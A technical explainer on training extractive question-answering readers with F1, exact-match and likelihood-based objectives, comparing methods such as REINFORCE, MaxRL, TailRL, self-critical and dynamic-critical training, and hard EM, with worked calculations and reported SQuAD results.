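A reader that chooses its span in one step can train on expected F1 without the policy gradient. A 150-word passage has $150 + 149 + \dots + 136 = 2{,}145$ spans of up to 15 words. A program can compute each span's F1 against the reference before training, because it doesn't depend on the model. The expected F1 is then the sum of each span's F1 times its current probability. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient of this sum, so there is no sampling noise and no need for a baseline.

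The same method works when start and end probabilities are separate. Let $F_{ij}$ be the F1 of the span from word $i$ to word $j$, with 0 for spans that are too long or end before they start. Then

$$J = \sum_{i,j} p^{\text{start}}_i\,p^{\text{end}}_j\,F_{ij}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial u_i} = p^{\text{start}}_i\left(\sum_j p^{\text{end}}_j F_{ij} - J\right).$$

A start word gains if the spans that begin with it have a higher average F1 than the model's answers overall, so "Champion" can gain while "Carolina" loses.

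Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, tested a close analogue in image recognition. Their model predicts a box around an object by choosing the box's centre, width and height from fixed lists, and the reward is the overlap between that box and the true one. Because the number of possible boxes is finite, they computed the probability and reward of every box and trained on the exact distribution of rewards. This matched or beat losses that directly compare the box's coordinates with the true ones. Their objective was a modified form of expected reward, described below, so the result is stronger evidence for exact summation than for expected overlap as the objective.

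Sampling becomes necessary when the model acts in several steps. A reader that chooses a span and then revises it three times has $2{,}145^4$, or about 21 trillion, possible paths through the passage. A language model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens can write more than $10^{22}$ five-token answers, not counting any reasoning or searches that come first.

Researchers in machine translation faced this problem earlier. In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues introduced sequence-level training. They started with a likelihood-trained model, since a model with random weights would almost never produce a sentence worth rewarding, and gradually used REINFORCE to train more of each output. In 2016, Shen and colleagues applied a related method, minimum risk training, to neural translation. This method trains the model to minimise its expected error under a translation metric. They approximated the sum over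 all translations with a sampled subset.

### What the optimum loses

The expected reward is a weighted average of the scores, so the model maximises it by putting all its probability on the answer with the highest score. The spread over other plausible answers disappears. Take the earlier example of annotators who disagree about the Super Bowl answer, and suppose that the model trains on one annotator's answer at a time. The table gives the best distribution under each objective, and the log-likelihood row equals the annotators' own frequencies:

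| Objective | Broncos | Denver Broncos | champion Denver Broncos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Expected exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected F1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Expected-F1 training thus converges on the answer that minimum Bayes risk decoding would pick from the likelihood-trained model. It avoids the extra computation at test time, but the model's probabilities no longer reflect the annotators' disagreement. A developer could therefore recover the best answer for exact match from the likelihood-trained model but not from the one trained on expected F1. Lin and Ie show that intermediate objectives sharpen the distribution gradually. For $q = 0.5$, the best probabilities are proportional to the squares of the annotators' frequencies, which gives 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26 here.

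If several answers share the top score, the objective does not determine how the model should divide its probability among them. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a model that always gives one correct answer gets the same expected reward as one that spreads its probability over all the correct answers. For example, in the passage about the coffee company, any way of dividing the probability between the two mentions of "Death Wish Coffee" earns an expected exact match of 1.

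Developers of language models often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. If $P_0$ is the starting model, the best distribution is then

$$P(a) \propto P_0(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}.$$

As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero with a 0/1 reward, this distribution approaches the starting model restricted to correct answers. In Dymetman's example, three correct answers start with probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 and end with 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, so their proportions stay the same. With F1 as the reward, the proportions change. At $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of an answer with an F1 of 0.8 falls by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ relative to that of an answer with an F1 of 1.

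This protection is weaker if the model can't represent the ideal distribution. For small $\beta$, the objective ranks the available distributions mainly by their share of correct answers. Dymetman compares a candidate that is correct 93% of the time and nearly keeps the original proportions with one that is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. With a small enough penalty, the objective ranks the second higher.

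Exact match and F1 don't register the lost spread because they score only one answer. It matters for systems that use the probabilities, for example to decide when to abstain. One repair is to change the reward. *SanSi* (2026), which trains a model to choose among listed options, subtracts the model's probability for the sampled option from its 0/1 reward. If $d_k$ is the target probability of option $k$, the average update follows

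$$\sum_k p_k (d_k - p_k)\,\nabla \log p_k = -\nabla\,\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - d_k)^2,$$

with the subtracted probability held constant while differentiating. The right-hand side involves half the Brier score, a squared-error measure that is lowest when the probabilities equal the targets. Over three runs, the accuracy of this method differed from that of supervised training by between −0.9 and +0.3 points, and its calibration error was lower each time. Policy-gradient training can therefore preserve useful probabilities, but only with a reward that differs from the benchmark score.

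### The link to likelihood when answers are right or wrong

With exact match as the reward, the expected reward is simply the probability $p$ that the model gives a correct answer. For a span reader, $p$ is the marginal likelihood. Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, use this identity to compare reinforcement learning with maximum marginal likelihood. On a single question the two gradients point the same way:

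$$\nabla \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p .$$

Expected reward adds the probabilities of answering each question correctly, whereas marginal likelihood multiplies them. Suppose one model answers two questions correctly with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another answers each with a probability of 0.5. Their total expected rewards are equal, but their marginal likelihoods are 0.09 and 0.25, so likelihood training favours the second model, which has a reasonable chance on both questions.

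Guu and colleagues also compare the weights that the two methods give to different ways of reaching a correct result. Reinforcement learning weights each one by its probability. Marginal likelihood divides that probability by the total for all correct ones, so even a hard question gets a total weight of 1. If two mentions of the answer have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, reinforcement learning uses those numbers as the weights, while marginal likelihood gives weights of about 0.91 and 0.09. Both methods favour the mention with the higher probability, even if only the other one supports the answer.

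This was a serious problem in their task of turning instructions into short programs. For each example, an average of at least 1,600 programs produced the right result, but almost none of them expressed the instruction's meaning. To address this, they searched more randomly and gave more equal weights to the programs that produced the right result. Reading comprehension also has accidental matches, as in the "Joan Rivers" example, but far fewer per question.

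Misra and colleagues express these methods as one update rule with two adjustable parts, which set how strongly to raise each candidate and which competitors to lower. Marginal likelihood and REINFORCE both lower competitors in proportion to the model's own probabilities, and differ only in how strongly they raise each candidate.

### Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning

For models that must sample, Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, give a way to move from expected reward towards likelihood. They start from the standard series for the logarithm:

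$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ independent samples are all wrong. One minus this is pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of them is right. Differentiating therefore gives

$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = \nabla p + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla\,\text{pass@}2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\nabla\,\text{pass@}3 + \dots$$

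Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The method, MaxRL, keeps the first $T$ terms, which multiplies the expected-reward gradient by $\left(1-(1-p)^T\right)/p$. The table compares this multiplier with that of GRPO, a widely used method that divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of samples:

| Objective | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
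| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 |
| MaxRL, $T = 16$ | 14.9 | 2 | 1.01 |
| MaxRL, $T = 128$ | 72.4 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Log-likelihood | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |

MaxRL differs from REINFORCE by one line of code. It divides the sum of the correct samples' gradients by the number of correct samples, $K$, instead of the total number of samples, $N$. If one of 16 samples is correct, that sample counts 16 times as much as it would in REINFORCE. Tajwar and colleagues prove that the average of this estimate is exactly the gradient of the objective with $T = N$. Drawing more samples therefore brings the objective closer to likelihood, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces noise. Like REINFORCE, MaxRL makes no update if no sample is correct, so it still needs a model that sometimes succeeds.

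They first tested the method on image classification, where a developer can also compute the likelihood directly. REINFORCE made little progress from a low starting accuracy, while MaxRL with enough samples closely followed cross-entropy training. In a maze task, MaxRL with 4 samples per maze beat a standard expected-reward method with 128 samples. On mathematics problems with two Qwen 3 models, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. Its pass@$k$ was also higher than that of both the starting model and the GRPO model in seven of eight comparisons. With 4,096 attempts at each of 30 competition problems, the larger model solved 27 after MaxRL and 23 after GRPO.

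Part of that advantage is in pass@$k$, which helps only if something can pick out the correct sample. Reading-comprehension benchmarks score a single answer, and the evidence on single-answer accuracy is less consistent. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), which mixes reinforcement learning with ordinary text training, REINFORCE finished with a mathematics accuracy of 24.81% and MaxRL with 23.99%, although MaxRL had the higher pass@$k$. *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) used MaxRL's normalisation to train a model that writes verified programs and found no large or consistent difference from GRPO in early, uncontrolled runs.

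Theory also gives a reason to doubt that likelihood is always the best target. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that each way of normalising the rewards amounts to maximising some function of $p$. The function is $p$ itself for REINFORCE, close to $\log p$ for training on correct samples only, and close to $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ for GRPO. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, studies the family of multipliers $p^{-\gamma}$, in which $\gamma = 0$ is expected reward and $\gamma = 1$ is likelihood. Zheng compares updates of equal length and argues that the best $\gamma$ depends on the evaluation metric, on how easily each question's probability moves and on the noise in the gradient. If the metric is single-sample accuracy and noise is ignored, $\gamma = 0$ gives the best small step of a given length, because expected reward is then the metric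 itself. The advantage of a likelihood-like weight then has to come from many steps of training, during which it helps the model learn to answer hard questions.

Given these results, exact match looks unpromising as a reward for a one-step span reader. The reader can compute $\log p$ exactly by adding the probabilities of the matching spans, so it can train on the objective that MaxRL approximates. The gradient of expected exact match would have the same direction on each question but give less weight to hard questions, which might help with mislabelled questions but would slow early training. A search agent can't compute $\log p$ this way, because the probability of its final answer is a sum over every possible sequence of searches.

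### Why graded F1 is different

An expected F1 of 0.8 isn't the probability of any particular event. The model might score 1 on 80% of its samples and 0 on the rest, or it might answer "champion Denver Broncos" every time and always score 0.8. The series for $\log p$ requires each sample to either pass or fail, so it doesn't apply to F1.

Tajwar and colleagues suggest maximising the logarithm of the mean reward instead, which worked better than GRPO in a maze task with graded scores. *Multimodal Generative Quantum Circuit Optimization with Verifier-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same rule and shows that its bias shrinks in proportion to the number of samples. For F1, the rule divides each question's expected-F1 gradient by its mean F1. This gives more weight to questions with a low average score but does not change the order in which the model prefers the spans within a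 question. If a model always answers "champion Denver Broncos", that question gets a weight of 1.25, hardly more than the 1 given to a solved question.

Another option is to count only an F1 of 1 as success, but that turns the reward back into exact match. Ramasubramanian and colleagues object that full marks may be rare or unattainable, and that with a lower threshold the model has no reason to improve once it has passed it. Their method, TailRL, uses every threshold $\tau$ at once:

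$$J_{\text{RL}} = \int_0^1 \Pr(R > \tau)\,d\tau, \qquad J_{\text{TailRL}} = \int_0^1 \log \Pr(R > \tau)\,d\tau .$$

The first formula is another way to write the expected reward. The second takes the logarithm at each threshold, which gives more weight to scores that the model rarely reaches. For a 0/1 reward, the second formula reduces to $\log p$.

In the three-span example above, the model passes any threshold below 0.8 with probability 0.8, and any threshold from 0.8 up to 1 with probability 0.3. The TailRL gradients are +0.20 for "Denver Broncos", 0 for "champion Denver Broncos" and −0.20 for "Carolina Panthers", compared with +0.09, +0.05 and −0.14 under expected F1. TailRL still gives the near miss a higher gradient than the wrong team, but it moves probability to the exact answer sooner.

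Ramasubramanian and colleagues found the largest difference when they trained a model to speed up computer programs. A correct program earned a reward equal to its speed-up, so copying the input earned 1. At the start, 74.4% of the model's programs were wrong and only 2.1% were both correct and faster. Models trained with two expected-reward methods learned to copy the input, with over 98% of programs correct and a mean reward just below 1. The model trained with TailRL wrote more incorrect programs but reached a mean reward of 2.92.

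A reader trained on expected F1 could similarly learn to predict a long span that is likely to contain part of the answer. The possible loss is smaller, since F1 can't exceed 1 and a near miss that scores 0.8 is only 0.2 below the maximum. The expected-reward gradient also still favours the exact span over the near miss, as long as the exact span keeps some probability.

Graded scores carry a further risk when all the sampled answers are wrong. An exact-match reward then produces no update, but F1 still trains the model towards the answers that share more words with the reference, even if they answer the question worse. Yang reports that partial credit for structural features of a program repeatedly made the final model worse, and recommends using such features only to filter out invalid outputs. Those runs were exploratory, and the features measured correctness more crudely than F1 does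 for a short answer.

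## Experiments on span-extracting readers rewarded with F1

In 2017 two research groups trained span-extracting readers on F1 and measured how much it helped on SQuAD. Xiong and colleagues at Salesforce built DCN+. In *Reinforced Mnemonic Reader for Machine Comprehension*, Hu, Peng and Qiu (2017) trained a reader first on likelihood and then on F1. Both groups reported gains of at most one point.

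### DCN+

DCN+ extends the dynamic coattention network (DCN), which predicts the start and end positions of an answer, then revises them until they stop changing or it reaches a step limit. The DCN's likelihood loss sums the cross-entropy of the marked positions over all steps. To train on F1, Xiong and colleagues sample a start and an end at every step and score only the final span. Because each prediction depends on the previous one, they use the policy gradient, with one sampled sequence of predictions per question.

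Their baseline is the F1 of the model's greedy answer, which comes from taking the most probable start and end at each step. Researchers call this self-critical training, and Rennie and colleagues had already used it for image captioning. If $\hat\tau$ is the sampled path, $\hat a$ its final span and $a^*$ the greedy answer, the update follows

$$\left[\text{F1}(\hat a) - \text{F1}(a^*)\right]\nabla \log P_\theta(\hat\tau).$$

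Training makes a sampled answer more probable if it outscores the greedy answer and less probable if it scores lower. The weight on the sample is its F1 minus the greedy answer's F1. If the reference is "Denver Broncos" and the greedy answer is "champion Denver Broncos", with an F1 of 0.8, sampling "Denver Broncos" gives a weight of +0.2 and sampling "Carolina Panthers" gives −0.8. The weight is zero when the two answers score the same, which happens often early in training, when neither answer shares a word with the reference.

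The model learns how to weight the likelihood loss $l_{ce}$ and the reward loss $l_{rl}$ through two extra parameters, $\sigma_{ce}$ and $\sigma_{rl}$:

$$l = \frac{l_{ce}}{2\sigma_{ce}^2} + \frac{l_{rl}}{2\sigma_{rl}^2} + \log \sigma_{ce}^2 + \log \sigma_{rl}^2 .$$

For a fixed positive loss, this is lowest when $\sigma^2$ is half the loss, which gives each loss a weight of one divided by its size. A likelihood loss of 2 would get a weight of 0.5, and a reward loss of 0.1 a weight of 10. The reward loss is the average amount by which the greedy answer outscores the samples, so its weight grows as that difference shrinks. If the samples scored as well as the greedy answer on average, the formula would have no minimum. Xiong and colleagues do not report the weights their model learned.

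They trained on both losses from the start because they thought a long likelihood stage would limit what the model explores afterwards. Without the cross-entropy term, the model found it extremely difficult to learn at all, which is expected because reward training starts slowly. With both terms, the model at first did worse than one trained on cross-entropy alone, but soon overtook it.

Xiong and colleagues then removed one component at a time and measured the scores on the SQuAD development set:

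| Model | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DCN+ | 74.5 | 83.1 |
| Without the mixture of experts | 74.0 | 82.4 |
| Without the mixed objective | 73.8 | 82.1 |
| Without the new encoder | 73.1 | 81.5 |
| Baseline DCN | 71.3 | 79.9 |

Removing the mixed objective lowers exact match by 0.7 points and F1 by 1.0. Removing the new encoder, which compares the question and the passage in two stacked layers instead of one, lowers them by 1.4 and 1.6. The mixture of experts is a decoder layer that uses the best two of several small networks for each input. Xiong and colleagues call its contribution minor, but removing it lowers the scores by 0.5 and 0.7, not much less than removing the mixed objective does.

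Exact match rose, although it should have stayed level or fallen if F1 training had merely moved the model from the best answer for exact match to the best answer for F1. The table allows a rough breakdown of the F1 gain. Answers that were not exact had an average F1 of 0.32 without the mixed objective and 0.34 with it. If the extra 0.7% of questions with exact answers had previously scored 0.32 each, they would account for about half of the one-point gain in F1, and better partial matches would account for the rest. If they had been near misses with an F1 of 0.8, they would account for only about 0.14 points.

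The published examples show a different kind of improvement from the one in the Warriors example. The argument for F1 training concerns answers that overlap with the label, but Xiong and colleagues say that DCN+ makes fewer mistakes about which entity is the answer. For example, when asked which game Thomas Davis said he would play in despite a broken bone, DCN+ correctly chose the Super Bowl, while the baseline chose another game in the passage. These examples compare the complete DCN+ with the baseline, so the new encoder may be responsible for the improvement.

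### The Reinforced Mnemonic Reader

Hu and colleagues argue that likelihood training in effect optimises exact match, which works badly when it is unclear where an answer starts and ends. Their main example is "why" questions, since the answer is often a long clause. Aniol and Pietron (2019), in *Ensemble Approach for Natural Language Question Answering Problem*, counted only 150 such questions among the 10,570 in SQuAD's development set. Raising F1 on these questions by 10 points would raise the overall F1 by only 0.14 points.

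In an earlier version of their paper, Hu and colleagues trained the reader on likelihood until it converged. They then fine-tuned it on a mixture of 99% expected F1 and 1% likelihood, using REINFORCE without a baseline, until F1 on the development set stopped improving. Exact match rose from 71.8 to 72.1 and F1 from 81.2 to 81.6. A 1% likelihood term would probably have been too small for DCN+, which started from scratch, but this reader already answered most questions well.

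In the final version they tried self-critical training and identified a problem they call convergence suppression. In their example, a sampled answer has an F1 of 0.8 and the greedy answer has an F1 of 1. The sample's weight is therefore −0.2, so training lowers the probability of both its start and end, even though the end is correct. In the Super Bowl passage, this would happen if the greedy answer were "Denver Broncos" and the sample were "champion Denver Broncos".

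Their fix, dynamic-critical training, compares the two answers and always raises the better one. If the sample scores at least as high as the greedy answer, the update is the same as in self-critical training. Otherwise it is

$$\left[\text{F1}(a^*) - \text{F1}(\hat a)\right]\nabla \log P_\theta(a^*).$$

The weight is never negative, so training never directly lowers a partly correct answer, although raising one answer still lowers its competitors.

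### Is convergence suppression a real problem?

A calculation with the same passage shows what happens on average. Suppose that the model gives "Denver" a start probability of 0.6 and "champion" 0.4, and gives "Broncos" an end probability of 0.9 and "Panthers" 0.1. The greedy answer is "Denver Broncos", which is correct. The last two columns show how each sample changes the score of "Broncos" as an end:

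| Sampled span | Probability | F1 | Self-critical | Dynamic-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver Broncos | 0.54 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| champion Denver Broncos | 0.36 | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Denver Broncos … Carolina Panthers | 0.06 | 0.33 | +0.60 | +0.07 |
| champion Denver Broncos … Carolina Panthers | 0.04 | 0.31 | +0.62 | +0.07 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 0.86 | +0.054 | +0.014 |

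Self-critical training makes the correct end position slightly less likely on 36% of samples and much more likely on 10%. The average update makes it more likely, and equals the gradient of expected F1 because the greedy answer's score does not depend on the sample. Convergence suppression is therefore noise from using a single sample, and drawing more samples per question would reduce it.

This reader could have avoided sampling. It refines its start and end distributions in two rounds without sampling a position along the way, so a program could have computed expected F1 exactly. For the longest SQuAD passage it accepts, 300 words, that would have meant summing over 4,395 spans of up to 15 words.

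Dynamic-critical training reduces the noise by giving up the guarantee that the average update follows expected F1. The cost appears when the greedy answer is only a near miss. In the earlier example with three spans and a single softmax, the average changes to the spans' scores are:

| Span | Probability | F1 | Expected F1 | Dynamic-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver Broncos | 0.3 | 1 | +0.090 | −0.006 |
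| champion Denver Broncos | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.050 | +0.050 |
| Carolina Panthers | 0.2 | 0 | −0.140 | −0.044 |

Whenever the model samples "Carolina Panthers", the fix rewards the near miss that the model already prefers, and on average this slightly lowers the probability of the exact answer. The likelihood term in the combined loss would raise that probability, so the error may not do much harm in practice.

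When the greedy answer is fully correct, the average dynamic-critical update is the likelihood gradient for that answer multiplied by one minus the model's expected F1. For questions that a converged reader already answers correctly, the method is therefore ordinary likelihood training with more weight on those where the model's predictions are less certain. This weighting could well be useful, but F1's partial credit affects only the size of the weight.

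Hu and colleagues report that removing reward training lowers exact match by 0.7 points and F1 by 0.9 on the SQuAD development set. Replacing the dynamic-critical method with the self-critical one lowers the scores by 0.4 and 0.5. Self-critical training therefore gained 0.3 and 0.4 over likelihood alone, the same as plain REINFORCE had gained in the earlier version. The dynamic-critical method's extra gain could come from less noise, but also from the additional likelihood training just described.

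### How far to trust a one-point gain

Neither group reports how much its scores vary between runs with different random seeds. A related system, described below, allows a rough estimate. It searches for passages before reading them, and its F1 score on an open-domain version of SQuAD has a reported standard error of 0.2 points over five runs. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.45 points for a single run and 0.63 for the difference between two runs. If DCN+ varies as much, its one-point gain is about 1.6 standard deviations of that difference.

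The choice of test questions also adds uncertainty. When Aniol and Pietron reran the Mnemonic Reader and QANet, the two models had different exact-match results on 19% of the development questions. Two versions of the same reader would probably differ on fewer. If they differed on 10%, the standard error of the difference in exact match would be about 0.3 points. A gain of 0.7 points would then be a little over two standard errors, and a gain of 0.3 would be about one.

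Aniol and Pietron's version of the Mnemonic Reader reached an exact match of 73.25 and an F1 of 81.57, but they do not say whether they used reward training, so their result does not count as a replication of the gain. Their version of Seo and colleagues' BiDAF reader had an F1 of 75.2, compared with 77.3 in the original paper. Differences in implementation can therefore matter more than the reward. Comparing versions of one system within a paper avoids most of this problem.

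In the earlier Mnemonic Reader experiment, the reward-trained model also got extra training and a different optimiser, and its training stopped when F1 peaked on the development set used for the reported scores. A fairer comparison would have continued likelihood training for as long, with the same stopping rule. Both groups ran these ablations only on SQuAD, although Hu and colleagues also tested their reader on TriviaQA.

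In every comparison, F1 rose 0.1 to 0.3 points more than exact match, as one would expect from rewarding F1. But this difference is small, and the agreement between the two papers is better evidence that the models improved slightly overall than of why they improved. Separating the effect of the metric from that of extra training requires tests that change the reward.

### Rewarding the choice of passage

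Other developers used F1 to train decisions that had no labels. In *R^3*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2017) built a system that retrieves single-sentence passages from a large collection. A ranker chooses one, and a reader extracts the answer from it. The team trained the reader on likelihood. They trained the ranker with REINFORCE because they knew the answer to each training question but not which passage supported it.

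As in the "Joan Rivers" example, a match can be accidental. For the question "What is the largest island in the Philippines?", one retrieved sentence includes the answer, "Luzon", but says only that Manila is there. Wang and colleagues first considered rewarding the ranker with the reader's log-likelihood, but this has no lower limit and made the gradients very noisy. They replaced it with a bounded reward:

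$$R = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if the answer is an exact match,} \\ \text{F1} & \text{if it shares some words with the reference,} \\ -1 & \text{if it shares none.}\end{cases}$$

The shaped reward changes which passages' scores training raises, as well as by how much. Suppose that three passages lead to the answers "Denver Broncos" (the correct one), "champion Denver Broncos" and "Carolina Panthers", and that the ranker gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The average shaped reward is 0.8, so the gradients on their scores are +0.36, 0 and −0.36. Under plain F1 they would be +0.09, +0.05 and −0.14, so training would also raise the score of the passage that produces the near miss.

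Wang and colleagues compared the reward-trained ranker with one that they trained to treat every passage containing the answer as correct. Each score is an average over five runs:

| Dataset | Supervised ranker (EM / F1) | Reward-trained ranker (EM / F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Quasar-T | 31.9 / 38.8 | 34.2 / 40.9 |
| SQuAD, open-domain | 27.2 / 35.8 | 29.1 / 37.5 |
| WikiMovies | 38.1 / 39.3 | 38.8 / 39.9 |
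| CuratedTREC | 27.7 / 33.4 | 28.4 / 34.3 |
| WebQuestions | 15.6 / 22.5 | 17.1 / 24.6 |

The standard errors range from 0.1 to 0.6, and the gain is significant on every dataset except CuratedTREC. This is stronger evidence than the two SQuAD ablations, but it supports a different claim. The reward supplied information that the supervised ranker lacked about which passages the reader could use.

A further test on Quasar-T, a set of trivia questions, compared the two rankers using the same likelihood-trained reader. Exact match was 33.1 with the reward-trained ranker and 31.8 with the supervised one. The reward-trained ranker's top passage contained the answer 40.3% of the time, compared with 28.8% for the supervised ranker, although the latter had been trained on exactly that criterion.

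Fakoor, Kainth and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Optimization of F-Measure for Retrieval-Based Personal Question Answering*, also changed the reward, for a voice assistant that retrieves notes a user has stored. Their F1 measures how well the set of retrieved notes matches the set of relevant ones, not token overlap. To keep a training signal when every prediction is wrong, they gave a reward of −0.5 when the model found no relevant note and −0.01 when F1 was above zero but at most 0.2. They also rewarded the model for returning nothing when no note was relevant, which F1 does not credit.

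Fakoor and colleagues trained first on cross-entropy alone, then on cross-entropy combined with a shaped F1 reward, and repeated the training with several random seeds. On questions that annotators had typed, F1 was 1.1% to 5.2% higher than with cross-entropy alone, depending on the network, the baseline and the confidence threshold. The gains were smaller on spoken questions. A differentiable approximation to F1, which needs no sampling, did 1.4% to 2.4% worse than cross-entropy. Fakoor and colleagues did not test plain F1 as a reward, so the effect of the shaping is unknown.

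### Rewarding the wording of the question

Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017), in *Ask the Right Questions*, left the reader unchanged and trained a second model to rewrite the question, rewarding it with the F1 of the answer the reader returned. Their system sends several versions of the question to the reader and selects one of the answers. On SearchQA, a dataset of clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, its F1 was 11.4 points higher than that of BiDAF with the original questions, according to *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (2018).

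The gain is much larger than the gains on SQuAD, partly because BiDAF started from a low score. Buck and colleagues found that successful rewrites resembled the output of search-engine techniques, such as reducing words to their stems, and looked quite different from natural paraphrases. The rewriting model had apparently learned which inputs suited BiDAF in particular.

In *Learning to Coordinate Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents for Diverse Query Reformulation*, Nogueira, Bulian and Ciaramita (2018) trained ten query-rewriting models on separate parts of the data and added a model to choose among the answers. Test F1 rose from 34.6 to 49.0 with BiDAF, an older reader, but with the pretrained reader BERT it was 69.1 both with and without rewriting.

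Some of the rewritten questions did lead BERT to better answers, since always choosing the best one would have raised F1 to 75.4. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that the questions and answers alone did not contain enough information to make that choice. The experiment shows that a large gain with a weak reader can disappear with a stronger one, but because it left BERT's weights unchanged, it does not show whether training BERT itself on F1 would have helped.

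### After pretrained readers

Pretraining raised scores much more than reward training had. In a rerun reported in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019), BERT reached an exact match of 84.9 and an F1 of 91.4 on the SQuAD development set, compared with 74.5 and 83.1 for DCN+. On SQuAD 2.0, *BERT* reports that its model, after two passes through the training data, reached an F1 5.1 points above the previous best system.

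Changes to pretraining brought further gains. *SpanBERT* (2019), which masks whole spans during pretraining, raised F1 by 2.0 points on SQuAD 1.1 and 2.8 on SQuAD 2.0 over its own BERT baseline. *Span Selection Pre-training for Question Answering* (2019) added a pretraining task and improved the smaller BERT model by 3 points on SQuAD 1.1 and nearly 6 on SQuAD 2.0.

These results probably explain most of the decline in reward training for span readers. Reward training had added about a point, but it brought noisy gradients and a second loss to balance. Pretrained readers also had fewer lost points for it to recover, as the F1 lost to wrong and partial answers fell from 16.9 points with DCN+ to 8.6 with BERT. SpanBERT's F1 on SQuAD 1.1 was 3.4 points above the human score, so developers had less reason to pursue small gains on that dataset.

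Some developers still changed the loss. *Dice Loss for Data-imbalanced NLP Tasks* (2019) trained pretrained readers with a loss related to F1 that needs no sampling. On SQuAD 1.1, this raised the F1 of XLNet, another pretrained language model, by 1.25 points and its exact match by 0.84. *Query-Based Named Entity Recognition* (2019) gives the basic form of the loss:

$$L = 1 - \frac{2\sum_i p_i g_i + \lambda}{\sum_i p_i^2 + \sum_i g_i^2 + \lambda},$$

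where $p_i$ is the probability of a start or an end at word $i$, $g_i$ is 1 at the labelled position and 0 elsewhere, and $\lambda$ is a constant.

This loss measures overlap between predicted and labelled positions, not between the words of two answers. If the model gives "Denver" a start probability of 0.6, the loss is the same whether the other 0.4 goes to "champion" or "Carolina". It is meant to handle the imbalance between one labelled position and many unlabelled ones. XLNet's gain was about as large as the gains from rewarding F1, even though this loss does not reward nearly correct answers. A one-point gain from a new loss is therefore weak evidence that the model improved because the loss was closer to the metric.

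Later papers still used F1 to reward decisions about what to read or ask. *Multi-step Retriever-Reader Interaction for Scalable Open-domain Question Answering* (2019) uses the F1 of the reader's answer to train a model that revises the search query at each step. *Exploring Fluent Query Reformulations with Text-to-Text Transformers and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains a pretrained language model to rewrite questions, but the reward still comes from BiDAF's answers. In *A Coarse to Fine Question Answering System based on Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a model can answer immediately and receive the answer's F1 as its reward, or narrow the text first and receive 1 if the remaining text contains the answer.

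*Question Answering with Texts and Tables through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reuses the reward from Wang and colleagues but reduces the penalty for an answer with no overlap from −1 to −0.5. The full penalty seemed excessive because the task was so hard. The system that the paper builds on had a test F1 of only 20.9. The reward also subtracts 0.02 for each retrieval to discourage unnecessary searches. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes exact match and F1 as rewards for search agents.

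## Experiments with likelihood losses that accept every matching answer

A developer can reduce the gap between the loss and the metric without using a reward, by having a program find every span in the passage whose text matches the reference and then training with a likelihood loss that accepts any of these spans as the label. Developers have little choice with some datasets, such as TriviaQA, which pairs existing trivia questions and answers with documents but doesn't mark where in a document the answer is.

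Let $Z$ be the set of matching spans and $P(z)$ the model's probability for span $z$. Marginal likelihood adds up the probabilities of all the matches, while best-span likelihood uses only the largest:

$$L_{\text{sum}} = -\log \sum_{z \in Z} P(z), \qquad L_{\text{best}} = -\log \max_{z \in Z} P(z).$$

Marginal likelihood is closer to the metric, since the sum inside the logarithm is the model's expected exact match. Min, Chen and colleagues developed the best-span loss in *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering* (2019). They call it hard EM, where EM stands for expectation-maximisation.

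One of their examples asks which composer the pianist Clara Wieck married in 1840. The document contains "Robert Schumann" six times, but only the fourth mention, which names him as Clara's husband, answers the question. Another mention is about an episode of *Seinfeld*. Suppose that a reader with a single softmax over all spans gives the fourth mention a probability of 0.3, the first 0.2 and the other four 0.05 each. The table shows how three losses would change the spans' scores, with a positive number meaning that training raises the score:

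| Span | Probability | First match as label | Sum of matches | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth mention | 0.30 | −0.30 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| First mention | 0.20 | +0.80 | +0.09 | −0.20 |
| Each other mention | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.02 | −0.05 |
| All non-matching spans together | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Loss | | 1.61 | 0.36 | 1.20 |

Training on the sum raises the probability of every mention, including the one about *Seinfeld*. The best-span loss raises only the mention the model already rates most probable, which here is the right one. If the model had rated the first mention most probable, the best-span loss would have reinforced that mistake.

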